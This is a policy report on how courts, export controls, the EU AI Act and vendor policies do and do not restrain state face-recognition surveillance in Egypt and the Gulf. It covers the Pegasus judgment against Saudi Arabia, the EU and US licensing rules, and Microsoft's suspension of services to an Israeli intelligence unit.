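In 2022 a judge refused Saudi Arabia immunity from a claim by Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist in London. The judge found it likely that the kingdom had infected his iPhones with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, and was behind a physical attack on him in London in August 2018. Saudi Arabia won permission to appeal but lost the appeal because it did not provide court-ordered security for costs. It has taken no part in the case since December 2023. In January 2026 Mr Justice Saini, in the High Court, gave judgment for Al-Masarir without a trial (*Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, 2026). The damages came to £3,025,662.83, according to his solicitors, Leigh Day (2026),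 mostly for the YouTube career that his depression had ended.

Collecting the money will be hard. Saudi Arabia had not paid the earlier costs orders of £150,000 and £180,000, and the judge thought Al-Masarir would probably have to enforce the judgment in another country. British law also protects most property of foreign states from seizure, even after they lose in court, unless they use it for business.

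Similar claims are pending against Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Rwanda. In *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*, Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk (2026) expect these claims to move faster now that immunity is settled. They warn that claimants must show injury or damage to property, because the exception does not cover a loss of privacy alone. US courts have read the equivalent exception to apply only when the entire wrong happens on American soil.

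### Why this does not help someone scanned in Cairo

The British cases depend on a device in Britain. When a camera scans a man in Cairo, the camera, the database and the officers are all in Egypt. Even if he moved to London the next day and became ill there, the exception would not apply, because the act that harmed him took place in Egypt. He would also need a psychiatric or physical injury, and a wrongful stop lasting an hour rarely causes one that a doctor would diagnose.

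If police in Cairo instead downloaded a photograph of a London demonstration and searched for the faces in Egypt's identity card records, they would identify people in Britain without interfering with any computer there. The majority's reasoning about hacked devices would probably not cover this, although no British court has decided such a case.

Someone identified by a police face search would also have trouble getting evidence, because the search leaves nothing on the person and the only record is on the police's computers. Spyware sits on the victim's own phone and communicates with servers over the internet, so experts can examine both. In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found a Pegasus operator that it called KINGDOM and linked to Saudi Arabia. Citizen Lab's *Saudi Arabia Ordered to Pay £3m to London Dissident Over Pegasus Spying* explains that al-Masarir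 had received messages with links to that operator. One of the researchers, Bill Marczak, became a key witness, and a leaked Pegasus product booklet helped the court understand how the software worked.

A claim against the company that supplied the system would not face state immunity in the same way, but it would face other obstacles.

### How investigators work from outside

Procurement papers are often the first trace of a system. A tender may state how many cameras a ministry wants, how many faces the database must hold and when the supplier must deliver. A contract award names the supplier. A later maintenance contract is stronger evidence that the system was installed, because a ministry is unlikely to pay for the upkeep of equipment it never installed. None of these papers shows whom the police search for. They are also available only when states publish their purchases, and security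 services often do not.

Commercial archives hold satellite images of the same spot taken months apart, so investigators can see when construction of a building started and when its car park filled up. El-Hamalawy and M_Osint published the coordinates of Egypt's Security Operations Center, so anyone can repeat their check. Street cameras are too small to count in satellite images, which also cannot show what happens inside a building.

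Investigators also study official films shot inside police facilities. They go through the footage frame by frame, match windows and skylines with maps, and look for product names on the screens. They use these names to find the manufacturers' manuals, which list what the products can do. Neither the manual nor the film proves that the police use a particular function.

Leaked files, such as the list of detainees from Aksu in Xinjiang, are much better evidence of what officials did to particular people, but researchers first have to check whether they are genuine. The files also go out of date, and a source may pass on only part of one. Publishing the names can put the people named at risk again.

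In February 2019 the Dutch security researcher Victor Gevers found that SenseNets, a Chinese face recognition company, had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held identity numbers, addresses and recent locations for more than 2.5 million people, many of them in Xinjiang, and had logged about 6.7 million locations in 24 hours. Tracking points had labels such as mosque, hotel and police station. The records were direct proof that the system was running and tracking named people, which announcements and tenders cannot provide.

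More often, a scan of the internet finds only a login page. Researchers can use it to identify the make of a camera system and its rough location, but not whether the system searches for faces. Guessing the password would be a crime in most countries, so careful researchers don't try. Well-run police networks are not connected to the public internet, so scans tend to find carelessly run ones.

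## What export controls cover and what they miss

A login page found in an internet scan often shows which company made the system, and that company is subject to its own government's export controls, which require a licence to sell certain goods abroad. Licensing officials can stop a system before anyone installs it, which no UN committee or foreign judge can do. But they can refuse only sales that need a licence, and ordinary cameras and face recognition software mostly don't need one.

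### How a sale comes to need a licence

The oldest tool is the control list, which covers goods and software that companies may not export without a licence. It describes products by their technical features, so an exporter can check a product against it without knowing anything about the customer. But engineers can design a product to fall just outside the description, and new products appear faster than governments can describe them.

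The EU's export control list, Annex I of its Dual-use Regulation, draws on lists that states negotiate, mainly in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries. "Dual-use" goods have both civilian and military or security uses. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, counted five categories of surveillance tools that the EU had added since 2013, all made specially for police and intelligence agencies. Governments have been unwilling to list surveillance products with wide civilian use because they fear disrupting legitimate trade.

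A catch-all control requires a licence for unlisted items when a forbidden use is known or likely. To apply it, someone has to find out what the buyer intends.

Governments can also restrict exports to named buyers. The best-known example is the US Entity List. Exports to the foreign organisations on it need a licence, which is usually refused. This works only if officials know which organisations to list, and a police force can still buy through one that isn't listed.

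### The EU's catch-all control, phrase by phrase

Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821, the current Dual-use Regulation, added a catch-all control for surveillance technology. It covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance items" that may be intended "for use in connection with internal repression" or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. A national authority can tell a company that it needs a licence. A company must also inform the authority if its own due diligence shows that the customer intends such a use, and the authority then decides whether the sale may go ahead.

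In guidelines for exporters published in October 2024, the European Commission tried to explain the few phrases that cause most of the difficulty.

The regulation defines a cyber-surveillance item as one "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information and telecommunication systems. Under the guidelines, "specially designed" means that the product was designed mainly for covert surveillance, although it may have other uses. A tool for hacking phones easily meets this definition. A video platform that counts cars, spots abandoned bags and also searches faces probably does not, because its maker can point to several other purposes. A program whose only function is to identify people by their faces in police video is harder to classify.

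Surveillance is "covert" when a person "cannot objectively expect to be under surveillance", a test that is hard to apply to street cameras. Under the guidelines, face recognition that can analyse stored video "could fall within the scope" of the definition. SIPRI's researchers reply that if the video comes from cameras in plain view, it is hard to see how the system was specially designed for covert surveillance.

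The SIPRI reading is the safer prediction of what an exporter's lawyer would advise, at least until a licensing authority or a court decides otherwise. One could object that a pedestrian in Cairo can see the camera but not the search. She may expect a guard to glance at a screen, but not expect software to find her in three weeks of recordings and give an officer her name. This seems a fair description of what is secret about face recognition. Under the guidelines, however, the question is the purpose of the design, and a vendor can say that it designed the software for cameras in plain view.

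If that reading is right, the control makes it harder to supply a ministry that hides a few cameras than one that puts thousands on poles. Publicity also helps the buyer. After Egypt's Interior Ministry released "Hidden World", its film about the Security Operations Center, a vendor could argue that Egyptians should expect such searches.

"Aware" is the other difficult word. The exporter has to notify the authority if it is aware, from its due diligence findings, that the customer intends a forbidden use. The guidelines define this as "positive knowledge of the intended misuse", which the exporter should assess case by case. They also refer exporters to the EU's rules on arms exports, which take into account the record of the buyer and its country. A company selling to Egypt would quickly find the UN Human Rights Committee's criticisms. It would know that the country is risky, but not that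 this customer plans to use this system for repression.

A company that asks few questions may be better placed than one that asks many. The regulation lets member states reduce that advantage by requiring a licence when the exporter merely has grounds for suspicion.

SIPRI's researchers wrote in October 2024 that use of the control had been limited, probably in part because exporters did not know how to apply it. Businesses commenting on a draft of the guidelines had asked for practical examples, but the final version contained none. The regulation required the Commission to evaluate the control after 10 September 2024. The researchers wanted that evaluation to settle which products the control covers, and suggested that officials, parliamentarians and campaign groups write case studies together.

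The regulation also requires the Commission to report how many applications authorities receive for cyber-surveillance items, for which destinations, and what they decide. These reports help people outside Egypt or the Gulf learn what European companies are selling there. However, the figures omit sales for which nobody applied. If vendors conclude that visible cameras fall outside the definition, a low number of applications or refusals is weak evidence of how much face recognition Europe exports.

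### The AI Act's bans stop at the EU's border

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned some of the uses of police technology that worry critics most. These include predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person, and inferring people's political opinions or religion from their faces or other biometric data. Police in the EU may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack.

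The AI Act's bans apply to systems that companies sell, supply or use in the EU. A German company cannot lawfully sell the police in Munich software for guessing people's religion, but it would not break the Act by selling the same software to the police in Cairo. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version that would have extended the bans to EU-based companies selling such systems elsewhere, but the final law left this out.

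Some of the Act may still affect exporters indirectly. It bans the use of AI to build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, so a company could not do this inside the EU and then sell the results abroad. Otherwise, the main EU rule that could stop a sale is Article 5 of the Dual-use Regulation. Its test is different, and a system can be illegal to use in the EU without counting as "covert" under Article 5.

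### What US rules cover, and a proposal that lapsed

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of dual-use goods. It has a separate category for police equipment, which it controls to promote human rights. BIS's *Crime control and detection* lists fingerprint computers and infrared viewers made for police, but not face recognition. The version current in February 2026, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Crime control and detection*, did not list face recognition either.

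BIS generally approves licences for listed police equipment unless there is civil disorder in the importing country or a risk that the buyer will use the equipment to abuse human rights. Since October 2020 it has also considered the human rights risk for nearly all other goods that need a licence. It does not review goods that need no licence.

In a July 2024 Federal Register notice, *Export Administration Regulations* (2024), BIS proposed adding face recognition systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning" to the crime-control list. Systems that only check whether someone may unlock a phone, start a car or enter a building would have remained exempt.

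BIS thus avoided the EU's problem with visible cameras. It argued that there was no longer an effective difference between systems that need a person's cooperation and systems that can work in secret. Its test was whether a system scanned crowds, as a network of cameras on poles does. Since US rules already require crime-control licences for Egypt and all six Gulf monarchies, a US vendor would have needed a licence to sell such a system to any of them.

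The second part of the proposal would have required exporters to get a licence to sell anything on the US control list to foreign police and security services, or to bodies doing their work, such as prisons and data centres. But this would have applied only to countries under a US arms embargo and a few others, including Iran and North Korea. Neither Egypt nor any Gulf monarchy is among them, so the police forces in this report could still have bought most US goods on the same terms as before.

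A third part, on services, would have required Americans to get a licence to support a foreign security body that BIS had named on the Entity List, even if they shipped nothing. It could have covered an engineer who keeps a system running, like FLIR's in Abu Dhabi, but only if BIS had been willing to name the customer.

Exporters had warned BIS against listing whole technologies. Eleven of the 22 comments on an earlier consultation favoured controls on uses and users instead, arguing that a list would catch harmless products, slow down US companies and soon be out of date. These objections are reasonable, and BIS tried to meet them by limiting the item control to crowd scanning. It expected fewer than 200 licence applications from the whole proposal, so the burden would have been modest.

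The proposal appears to have been abandoned, and nobody has announced a final rule. *Exports, trade remedy proceedings among rules on DOC docket*, a summary of the Commerce Department's 2025 regulatory agenda by the US law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists as withdrawn a proposed rule to change which items are controlled for crime-control reasons. That is very probably the face recognition proposal, although the summary does not give its number. The department's next agenda, described in the firm's *Tariffs, trade remedies, export controls among rules on DOC docket*, includes no rule on face recognition but keeps a companion proposal on military and intelligence customers, which BIS had published on the same day as the face recognition proposal.

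According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), BIS had also aimed to control certain systems for monitoring telecommunications networks by July 2025, in line with partner countries. But the later agenda lists that rule among long-term actions, which the department does not expect to take within a year.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

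While the face recognition proposal lapsed, BIS eased exports to the United Arab Emirates. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) took effect on 10 July. BIS justified it by citing US-UAE defence ties, Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's own export controls.

The change works through a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export without applying for a licence. US rules bar most such exceptions for police equipment, but eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* shows that they allow Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). The July rule made the UAE fully eligible for STA and approved its government agencies to receive goods under the exception, including goods controlled for crime-control reasons. Exporters must still keep records and meet the exception's other conditions.

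BIS considers the risk of human rights abuse when it reviews a license application. If an exporter can use STA for a product such as a fingerprint computer, there is no application, so BIS does not consider that risk in advance. BIS expects about 50 fewer applications a year across all types of goods. Few of them would probably have been for police equipment, but with each one an official could have asked how the buyer would use the product.

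The effect on face recognition is smaller, because US vendors could already sell most of it without a licence. Even if BIS had adopted its 2024 proposal, the new rule would probably have let them sell crowd-scanning systems to Emirati agencies. The approval does not cover state-owned companies or contractors, and it is unclear whether it covers the police of a single emirate, such as Dubai's. BIS can withdraw an exception without notice, and restrictions on listed buyers still apply.

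The rule also lets UAE government agencies buy advanced AI chips without a licence. The technology group G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same permission until April 2027. Presight, which is developing tools for Abu Dhabi's police, belongs to the G42 group but is not on the list of approved companies.

Access to such chips matters little for searching faces. Face recognition systems commonly store each face as a list of 512 numbers. At that size, comparing one face with 10 million others takes about five billion multiplications, which an ordinary graphics card can do in well under a second. The chips matter more for newer systems that pass video to a language model, which need far more computing power per minute of footage. US chip controls are therefore a poor way to limit face recognition and a somewhat better way to limit typed searches of video across a whole city.

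### Hikvision, Dahua and the Entity List

In October 2019 BIS added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List because of the repression in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. By July 2024 BIS had listed 103 organisations for human rights reasons, according to the Federal Register notice on face recognition.

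The Entity List restricts only what others may sell to Hikvision, so police in Dubai or Cairo can lawfully buy its cameras. The listing would affect these buyers only if a lack of US parts or software stopped Hikvision from making a product.

US rules can reach goods that never enter the United States. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026). Two of its German subsidiaries had supplied Huawei with sensors and software from plants that relied on equipment based on US technology. Bosch reported the violations itself. The rule it broke applies only to Huawei and certain other companies that BIS has singled out, not to every company on the Entity List.

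Listed companies can also buy through subsidiaries. BIS has traditionally applied restrictions only to the organisations it names, so a supplier may sell to an unlisted subsidiary unless it knows that the goods are going to the parent. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations. BIS suspended the rule within weeks as part of trade negotiations with China.

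The Affiliates Rule would have taken effect automatically when its suspension ended on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it until 10 January 2027. A measure that could increase pressure on surveillance companies is therefore now being used as leverage in trade talks. Miller & Chevalier counted no additions to or removals from the list itself in the first half of 2026, compared with 143 additions in 2025.

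### One sale, three vendors

A hypothetical sale, similar to the one Honeywell made in Egypt's new capital, shows how the rules work together. A property developer in Cairo, owned by government ministries, orders a command centre and 6,000 cameras, of which 200 are thermal cameras for a perimeter fence and the rest are ordinary. The software can detect crowds and abandoned bags and can search recorded video for a face. The developer tells vendors that the police will have access.

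A German vendor would first check Annex I. It lists some thermal cameras, so the vendor may need a licence for the 200 thermal cameras. The ordinary cameras and the video software are not listed. Germany also has a national list, which includes systems that store surveillance data for later use by security agencies. These are mainly systems for communications data, so a video archive would probably fall outside it.

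The vendor's lawyers would then consider Article 5. Because the cameras are visible and the software has several uses, they would probably conclude that the system was not specially designed for covert surveillance. If they were unsure, they would ask what the company knew about the customer's plans. Police access alone does not prove that the customer plans repression, but a request for a demonstration of how to find people who attended a protest would be much stronger evidence. A careful vendor would then notify the licensing authority, which could refuse a licence.

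If Germany refused, the developer could approach a company in another EU country. If the sale was essentially the same, that country's authority would have to consult Germany first, but it could still approve the sale.

A US vendor may again need a licence for the thermal cameras. Only that licence application would let BIS consider Egypt's human rights record, because its human rights test also covers goods controlled for other reasons. But the application would cover only 200 cameras along a fence, the least intrusive part of the system, and the vendor could leave them out and ship the rest. If the 2024 proposal had become law, the result would depend on whether the face search was designed for scanning crowds. The developer would also have to be off the Entity List, as would the police if the vendor knew they would receive the goods.

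Hikvision's place on the US Entity List makes it harder for the company to buy US parts but does not stop it from selling its own equipment abroad. China's Export Control Law of 2020 requires officials to consider national security, international obligations, the destination and the end user, but it has no human rights test like the American one. A Chinese vendor would also have little reason to fear that officials would refuse the export, since the Chinese state uses the same type of equipment at home.

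| Part of the order | German vendor | US vendor | Chinese vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,800 ordinary cameras | No licence | No licence | No human rights check |
| 200 thermal cameras | Licence for some models | Licence for some models, with a human rights test | Depends on China's own security rules |
| Face search in recorded video | Licence only if it counts as covert surveillance and the vendor knows of intended repression, or if the authority demands one | No licence, since the 2024 proposal lapsed | No human rights check |
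| Police access | Evidence about intended use | Matters if the police are on the Entity List | No effect |

All three vendors could most likely deliver the cameras, the software and the command centre without any official examining what the police would do with them. A European vendor has the strongest legal reason to ask about police use. This example assumes that the developer is open about police access. If it described the project as traffic management, the three governments would have little information to act on.

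### Whether controls reduce supply

An export control that stopped one vendor might not stop the sale, because the buyer could go to another. The best evidence on this market is *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, which covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 with buyers in 136 countries. In a count published in 2023, Chinese companies had made 201 deals involving face recognition and US companies 128.

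The economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy face recognition from China, and that they bought more of it in years of domestic unrest. These states did not show the same preference for American AI or for Chinese exports of other advanced technologies.

This does not establish that Chinese vendors caused the repression. A government that expects unrest may both buy cameras and arrest opponents, and Chinese companies may win contracts through low prices or cheap loans. Counting deals also gives a trial in one police station the same weight as a citywide network. Since neither the EU nor the United States had put face recognition on its control list, the data cannot show the effect of doing so.

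These figures give some idea of how much a US control acting alone could achieve. If the United States had blocked half of its companies' 128 deals and three quarters of the affected buyers had found another vendor, only 16 deals would have been lost, or about 5 per cent of the Chinese and American total. If only half of those buyers had switched, the loss would have been 32 deals, or about 10 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on how easily buyers can switch, which nobody has measured.

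State buyers in Egypt and the Gulf already use American, Chinese and local suppliers, so switching between them looks easy. This does not show that any buyer has switched because a foreign government refused a licence. Some local products may also contain foreign components.

Hikvision's growth suggests that a listing does not cripple a large vendor. Its revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019, the year BIS listed it, to about 92 billion in 2024. But most of its sales are in China, and it might have grown faster without the listing.

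In February 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Sandvine, a Canadian company that sells equipment for inspecting internet traffic, to the Entity List because Egypt's government had used its products for mass web monitoring and censorship. Sandvine changed its leadership and business policy and promised to leave dozens of countries, including Egypt. BIS removed it from the list that October.

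This is the clearest case of an export control changing what a vendor would sell to Egypt, and it worked because the company depended on US suppliers and customers in democracies. The case involved internet equipment, not cameras. BIS made the vendor withdraw, but Egypt may have found a replacement, so Egyptians may be monitored as closely as before.

Export controls may have more effect after a sale than before it. A ministry choosing its first system can compare a dozen vendors, but one that has connected thousands of cameras to a single platform needs that vendor's updates, spare parts and technicians, and replacing the system could take years. Software updates and spare parts can need export licences, so an exporting government that learned of abuse could in principle cut them off. For ordinary face recognition, US rules would allow this only if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)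 listed the customer or the vendor, or put the product on its control list.

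## Vendor policies and the legal liability of suppliers

A vendor can refuse an order or stop supporting a system already in use without a government's permission. Most large vendors of police technology have published some commitment to human rights, and a few name uses they will not support. But a vendor can enforce those limits only if it knows how the police use the product.

### What a vendor can see after a sale

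Many police forces run face recognition on servers in their own buildings. The vendor installs the software, trains the operators and leaves. After that, it knows only what the customer tells it and what its technicians notice during repairs. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged in a statement about its work for Israel's defence ministry that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

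With cloud hosting, the police rent computers in the vendor's data centres. The vendor bills them by usage, so it knows which services they have switched on, how much data they store and in which country. It could often read the data too, but cloud companies promise business customers not to, and a police force can encrypt its files with keys that the vendor does not hold.

| Way to restrict use | System on the police's own servers | System in the vendor's cloud |
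|---|---|---|
| Refusing a sale | The vendor knows what the buyer says in the tender and the negotiations | The same, and the vendor can also require approval for each use |
| Contract terms | The vendor learns of a breach only if someone reports it | Bills and usage records may hint at a breach |
| Technical limits | The vendor can leave out a feature or cap the number of faces, but sees no searches | The vendor can remove a feature for every customer and count requests |
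| Audit | The police have to hand over their logs | The vendor has its own usage records, but not the content unless it breaks its privacy promise |
| Ending service | The software may run for years without updates, or until a licence expires | The vendor can switch it off at once, but the police may have copied the data |

Contract terms are the weakest vendor safeguard for software on police servers, because a force that breaks them has a strong reason to hide it. Technical limits do not depend on the customer's honesty. Vendors commonly sell video software by the number of cameras or stored faces, and the software accepts no more than the customer has paid for. A vendor could use the same mechanism to limit a system to 1,000 faces, which would stop police from loading a national identity database into it. No vendor is known to have done this in Egypt or the Gulf.

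Vendors can cut off equipment in police stations if it needs regular renewal. In February 2025 the Israeli company Cellebrite, whose tools unlock phones, stopped some Serbian customers from using its products after Amnesty International reported that Serbian authorities had used the tools against a journalist and activists.

### Whether the American bans reach foreign police

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits on police face recognition within one week in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Their limits differed, which matters a great deal outside the United States.

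IBM said it would stop selling face recognition for the foreseeable future (Fortune, 2020). Because IBM withdrew a product instead of excluding a type of customer, the decision applies to police in every country. But IBM described the withdrawn software as "general purpose", which left room for custom work. In 2023 it won a British contract worth about £55 million for a biometric platform that would let police and immigration officers search faces. IBM said this was consistent with its pledge.

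The pledge may not cover related products either. At a 2019 conference in Dubai, an IBM representative told BuzzFeed News that the company would like to sell its PowerAI Vision software to the UAE's police and security services. A spokesperson pointed out that the software could label objects in a video but not recognise individual faces. IBM and other companies at the conference showed systems that could measure a crowd or pick out people who lingered or wore a certain piece of clothing. A police force could use such a system against a demonstration without identifying anyone.

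Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition, its cloud image-analysis service, for a year, then extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021. Its executives say the ban applies to police worldwide and that they have kept to it, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. Charles Forrest, a former employee who sued the company in Britain, alleges that it sold Rekognition to British police and indirectly sold face recognition to Russia.

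The ban's wording is narrower than "police worldwide" suggests. An Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly that it applied to police departments' use of the face comparison feature "in connection with criminal investigations". An Emirati official looking for expired visas, or a Saudi official looking for pilgrims without permits, could argue that the search was not a criminal investigation, and a state security agency could argue that it was not a police department. When Computer Weekly asked whether the ban covered federal agencies such as the FBI, the spokesperson said only that nothing the US Justice Department had disclosed showed the FBI violating it.

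Amazon had also written terms for police before the suspension. According to its 2022 proxy statement, AWS, its cloud division, requires any law enforcement agency that uses Rekognition in criminal investigations to disclose publicly that it uses face recognition and to summarise its safeguards. If Amazon lifted the suspension and kept this term, a police force in the Gulf that became a customer would have to publish more than its country's law requires.

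Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company would not sell face recognition to police departments in the United States, as Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*. The ban was to last until strong regulation grounded in human rights was in force, and it still applied in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?*. Anyone who sets up the service must agree not to use it for a US police department. Microsoft has made no matching promise about the police of any other country.

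But Microsoft also has a code of conduct for all customers of its AI services, and the version of April 2025 reaches foreign police in several ways:

- No police force in the world may use real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, such as those on officers' bodies or dashboards, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Patrol cars like Kuwait's and a robot like Dubai's DPR2 would both break this rule if they used Microsoft's service.
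- No customer may identify people in real time, or track them persistently, without their valid consent. This would rule out searching live street video for people on a watchlist.
- No customer may identify people by their faces at all unless Microsoft has approved it.
- Inferring sensitive information about people requires their explicit consent, except when authorities do it lawfully under judicial oversight "in a jurisdiction that maintains a fair and independent judiciary".

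The last rule is unusual because it makes a technical permission depend on the state of a country's courts. That permission would be hard to justify in Egypt, which ranks 135th out of 143 on the Rule of Law Index. But the code does not name the countries that qualify, so Microsoft decides which ones do.

Microsoft wrote its AI code of conduct partly to align with laws such as the EU's AI Act, and some of its bans closely resemble the Act's. For example, the code bars customers from predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile. The Act does not stop a European company from selling such software to Cairo, but Microsoft's terms also apply to customers there. The terms therefore extend part of the EU's rules to places the Act does not cover, for as long as Microsoft keeps those terms.

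The main use the code leaves open is the search of recorded video by foreign police, which would require Microsoft's approval. Microsoft says that only customers who work directly with its account teams can apply, that applicants must choose from a list of permitted uses, and that it decides at its sole discretion. Outsiders cannot check these decisions because they cannot see which police forces have applied or how Microsoft responded.

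Some of Microsoft's limits work without vetting. At the Dubai conference, it displayed software that purportedly detected people's age and emotional state. It has since removed emotion and gender detection from its face service, so customers cannot misuse those features there.

None of this reporting shows that IBM, Amazon or Microsoft sold face recognition to Dubai's police. The police were seeking NEC's software and using Hikvision's cameras, and neither NEC nor Hikvision made a pledge like IBM's. The companies with the strictest rules therefore do not appear to be the main suppliers.

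### What the region's actual suppliers say

Honeywell did not answer Context's questions about the cameras in Egypt's new capital, and no law obliged it to. The useful questions were simple, such as whether the contract forbids face recognition, which agency watches the video and whether Honeywell still maintains the system. A company could answer all three without revealing anything useful to criminals.

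In Dubai, several vendors replied to BuzzFeed News but promised little. SenseTime said it complied with local laws and had internal processes to prevent misuse. BriefCam, an Israeli company owned by Canon, said it expected customers to follow the law and uphold civil rights. Its staff had just demonstrated a search that found dozens of women in red dresses in a shopping mall. A promise to follow local law does not restrain the police where the law exempts them. Huawei, which had displayed a platform that an official said could blacklist individuals, declined to comment, as did Hikvision.

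The larger suppliers' published policies differ more in how anyone could enforce them than in their wording. NEC adopted principles on AI and human rights in 2019 that include fairness, privacy and proper use by customers. Huawei says it respects the UN's principles on business and human rights. Neither policy gives a person stopped by police in Dubai a way to find out whether the vendor applied its principles there.

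Hikvision went further than most vendors in 2019, when it hired an outside team under Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, to review its police projects in Xinjiang. By the company's account, the team did not find that Hikvision had entered five projects there with the intent to knowingly take part in abuses. That finding concerns the company's intent, and even if it was correct, police could have used the cameras to detain innocent people. In late 2024 Hikvision announced that five subsidiaries were ending their contracts in Xinjiang. By then the company had been on the US Entity List for five years, so pressure from abroad probably mattered more than the review.

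The French company Idemia is the only one of these vendors that activists have sued over the quality of its policy. A 2017 French law requires very large companies to publish a plan for preventing serious human rights abuses connected with their business. In 2022 campaign groups sued Idemia, arguing that its plan ignored the risks of the biometric equipment it had sold for Kenya's national identity scheme. The parties settled after mediation, and Idemia agreed to revise the plan. The lawsuit improved the plan and may have improved later decisions, but it came too late to affect the Kenyan sale.

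Abu Dhabi's Presight is in the weakest position to refuse its own police. It belongs to the technology group G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Whatever Presight publishes about responsible AI, its managers would need a very good reason to turn down a project the security services wanted. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. He is better placed than most outsiders to ask questions, though Microsoft also has more to lose if he does.

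### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

The best-documented case of a cloud vendor cutting off a state customer involves an intelligence unit, not a police force. From 2022, Unit 8200 of the Israeli military, which intercepts communications, reportedly used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) explains that the unit lacked the infrastructure to hold an entire population's calls, so it turned to Microsoft.

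Microsoft's own review did not find the archive of Palestinian phone calls that an Israeli military intelligence unit kept on its cloud servers. After employees protested, the company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of staff and reviewed documents. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that it had found no sign that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. On 6 August the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on the archive, drawing on intelligence sources and leaked documents. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again, and on 25 September it switched off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

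Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the second review used only Microsoft's own business records. Without reading the ministry's files, the investigators found evidence of its storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith credited the *Guardian*, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy promise to the customer. So Microsoft already had the records that supported the story, but nobody had checked them for this evidence until the journalists published.

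The size of the archive should have prompted that question. The leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands. Uncompressed phone audio takes about 29 megabytes an hour, so that much space would hold around 400 million hours of calls, or more than 70 hours for every Palestinian in Gaza and the West Bank. It is unclear whether all of the data belonged to Unit 8200, and militaries also store other kinds of data, but few ordinary customers need so much space.

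The kind of billing record that confirmed the phone archive would probably not reveal a face search covering every adult in Egypt. If the software stores each face as 512 four-byte numbers, 100 million faces take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A vendor that ran the face search itself could count the requests, but a police force that rented plain computers and installed its own software would look much like any other customer.

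Microsoft has still only partly disclosed which services it suspended. The EFF, a US digital rights group, complained about this in May 2026, and the company's final report that June, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, refers only to "specified" subscriptions and services. Microsoft gave Israel's defence ministry a chance to show that it had used them properly. Microsoft also continued to supply other software and protect Israel's networks. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) describes a letter in which it and other groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to serious abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

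The unit seems to have lost little. The cut came fifty days after the *Guardian*'s article. Israeli military officials told local media that they had backed up the data in advance and that their operations suffered no damage, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. Intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. CBS News asked Amazon and the Israeli military about this, but neither had replied by the time it published.

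In the longer term, Microsoft's role as a supplier shrank. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that defence IT units moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. The ministry wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026, but on a smaller scale and mainly for simpler products such as desktop software. Amazon and Google had agreed to build data centres inside Israel, partly to keep government data beyond the reach of foreign regulators.

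Berger sees the case as evidence that technology companies can restrain state surveillance when courts and internal watchdogs defer to the security services. He also warns that if companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies will stop relying on them. That would be difficult for an agency that needs thousands of terabytes, as Unit 8200 did when it went to Microsoft because it lacked the capacity itself. But a police force that only wants to search faces could buy the necessary servers in a few weeks.

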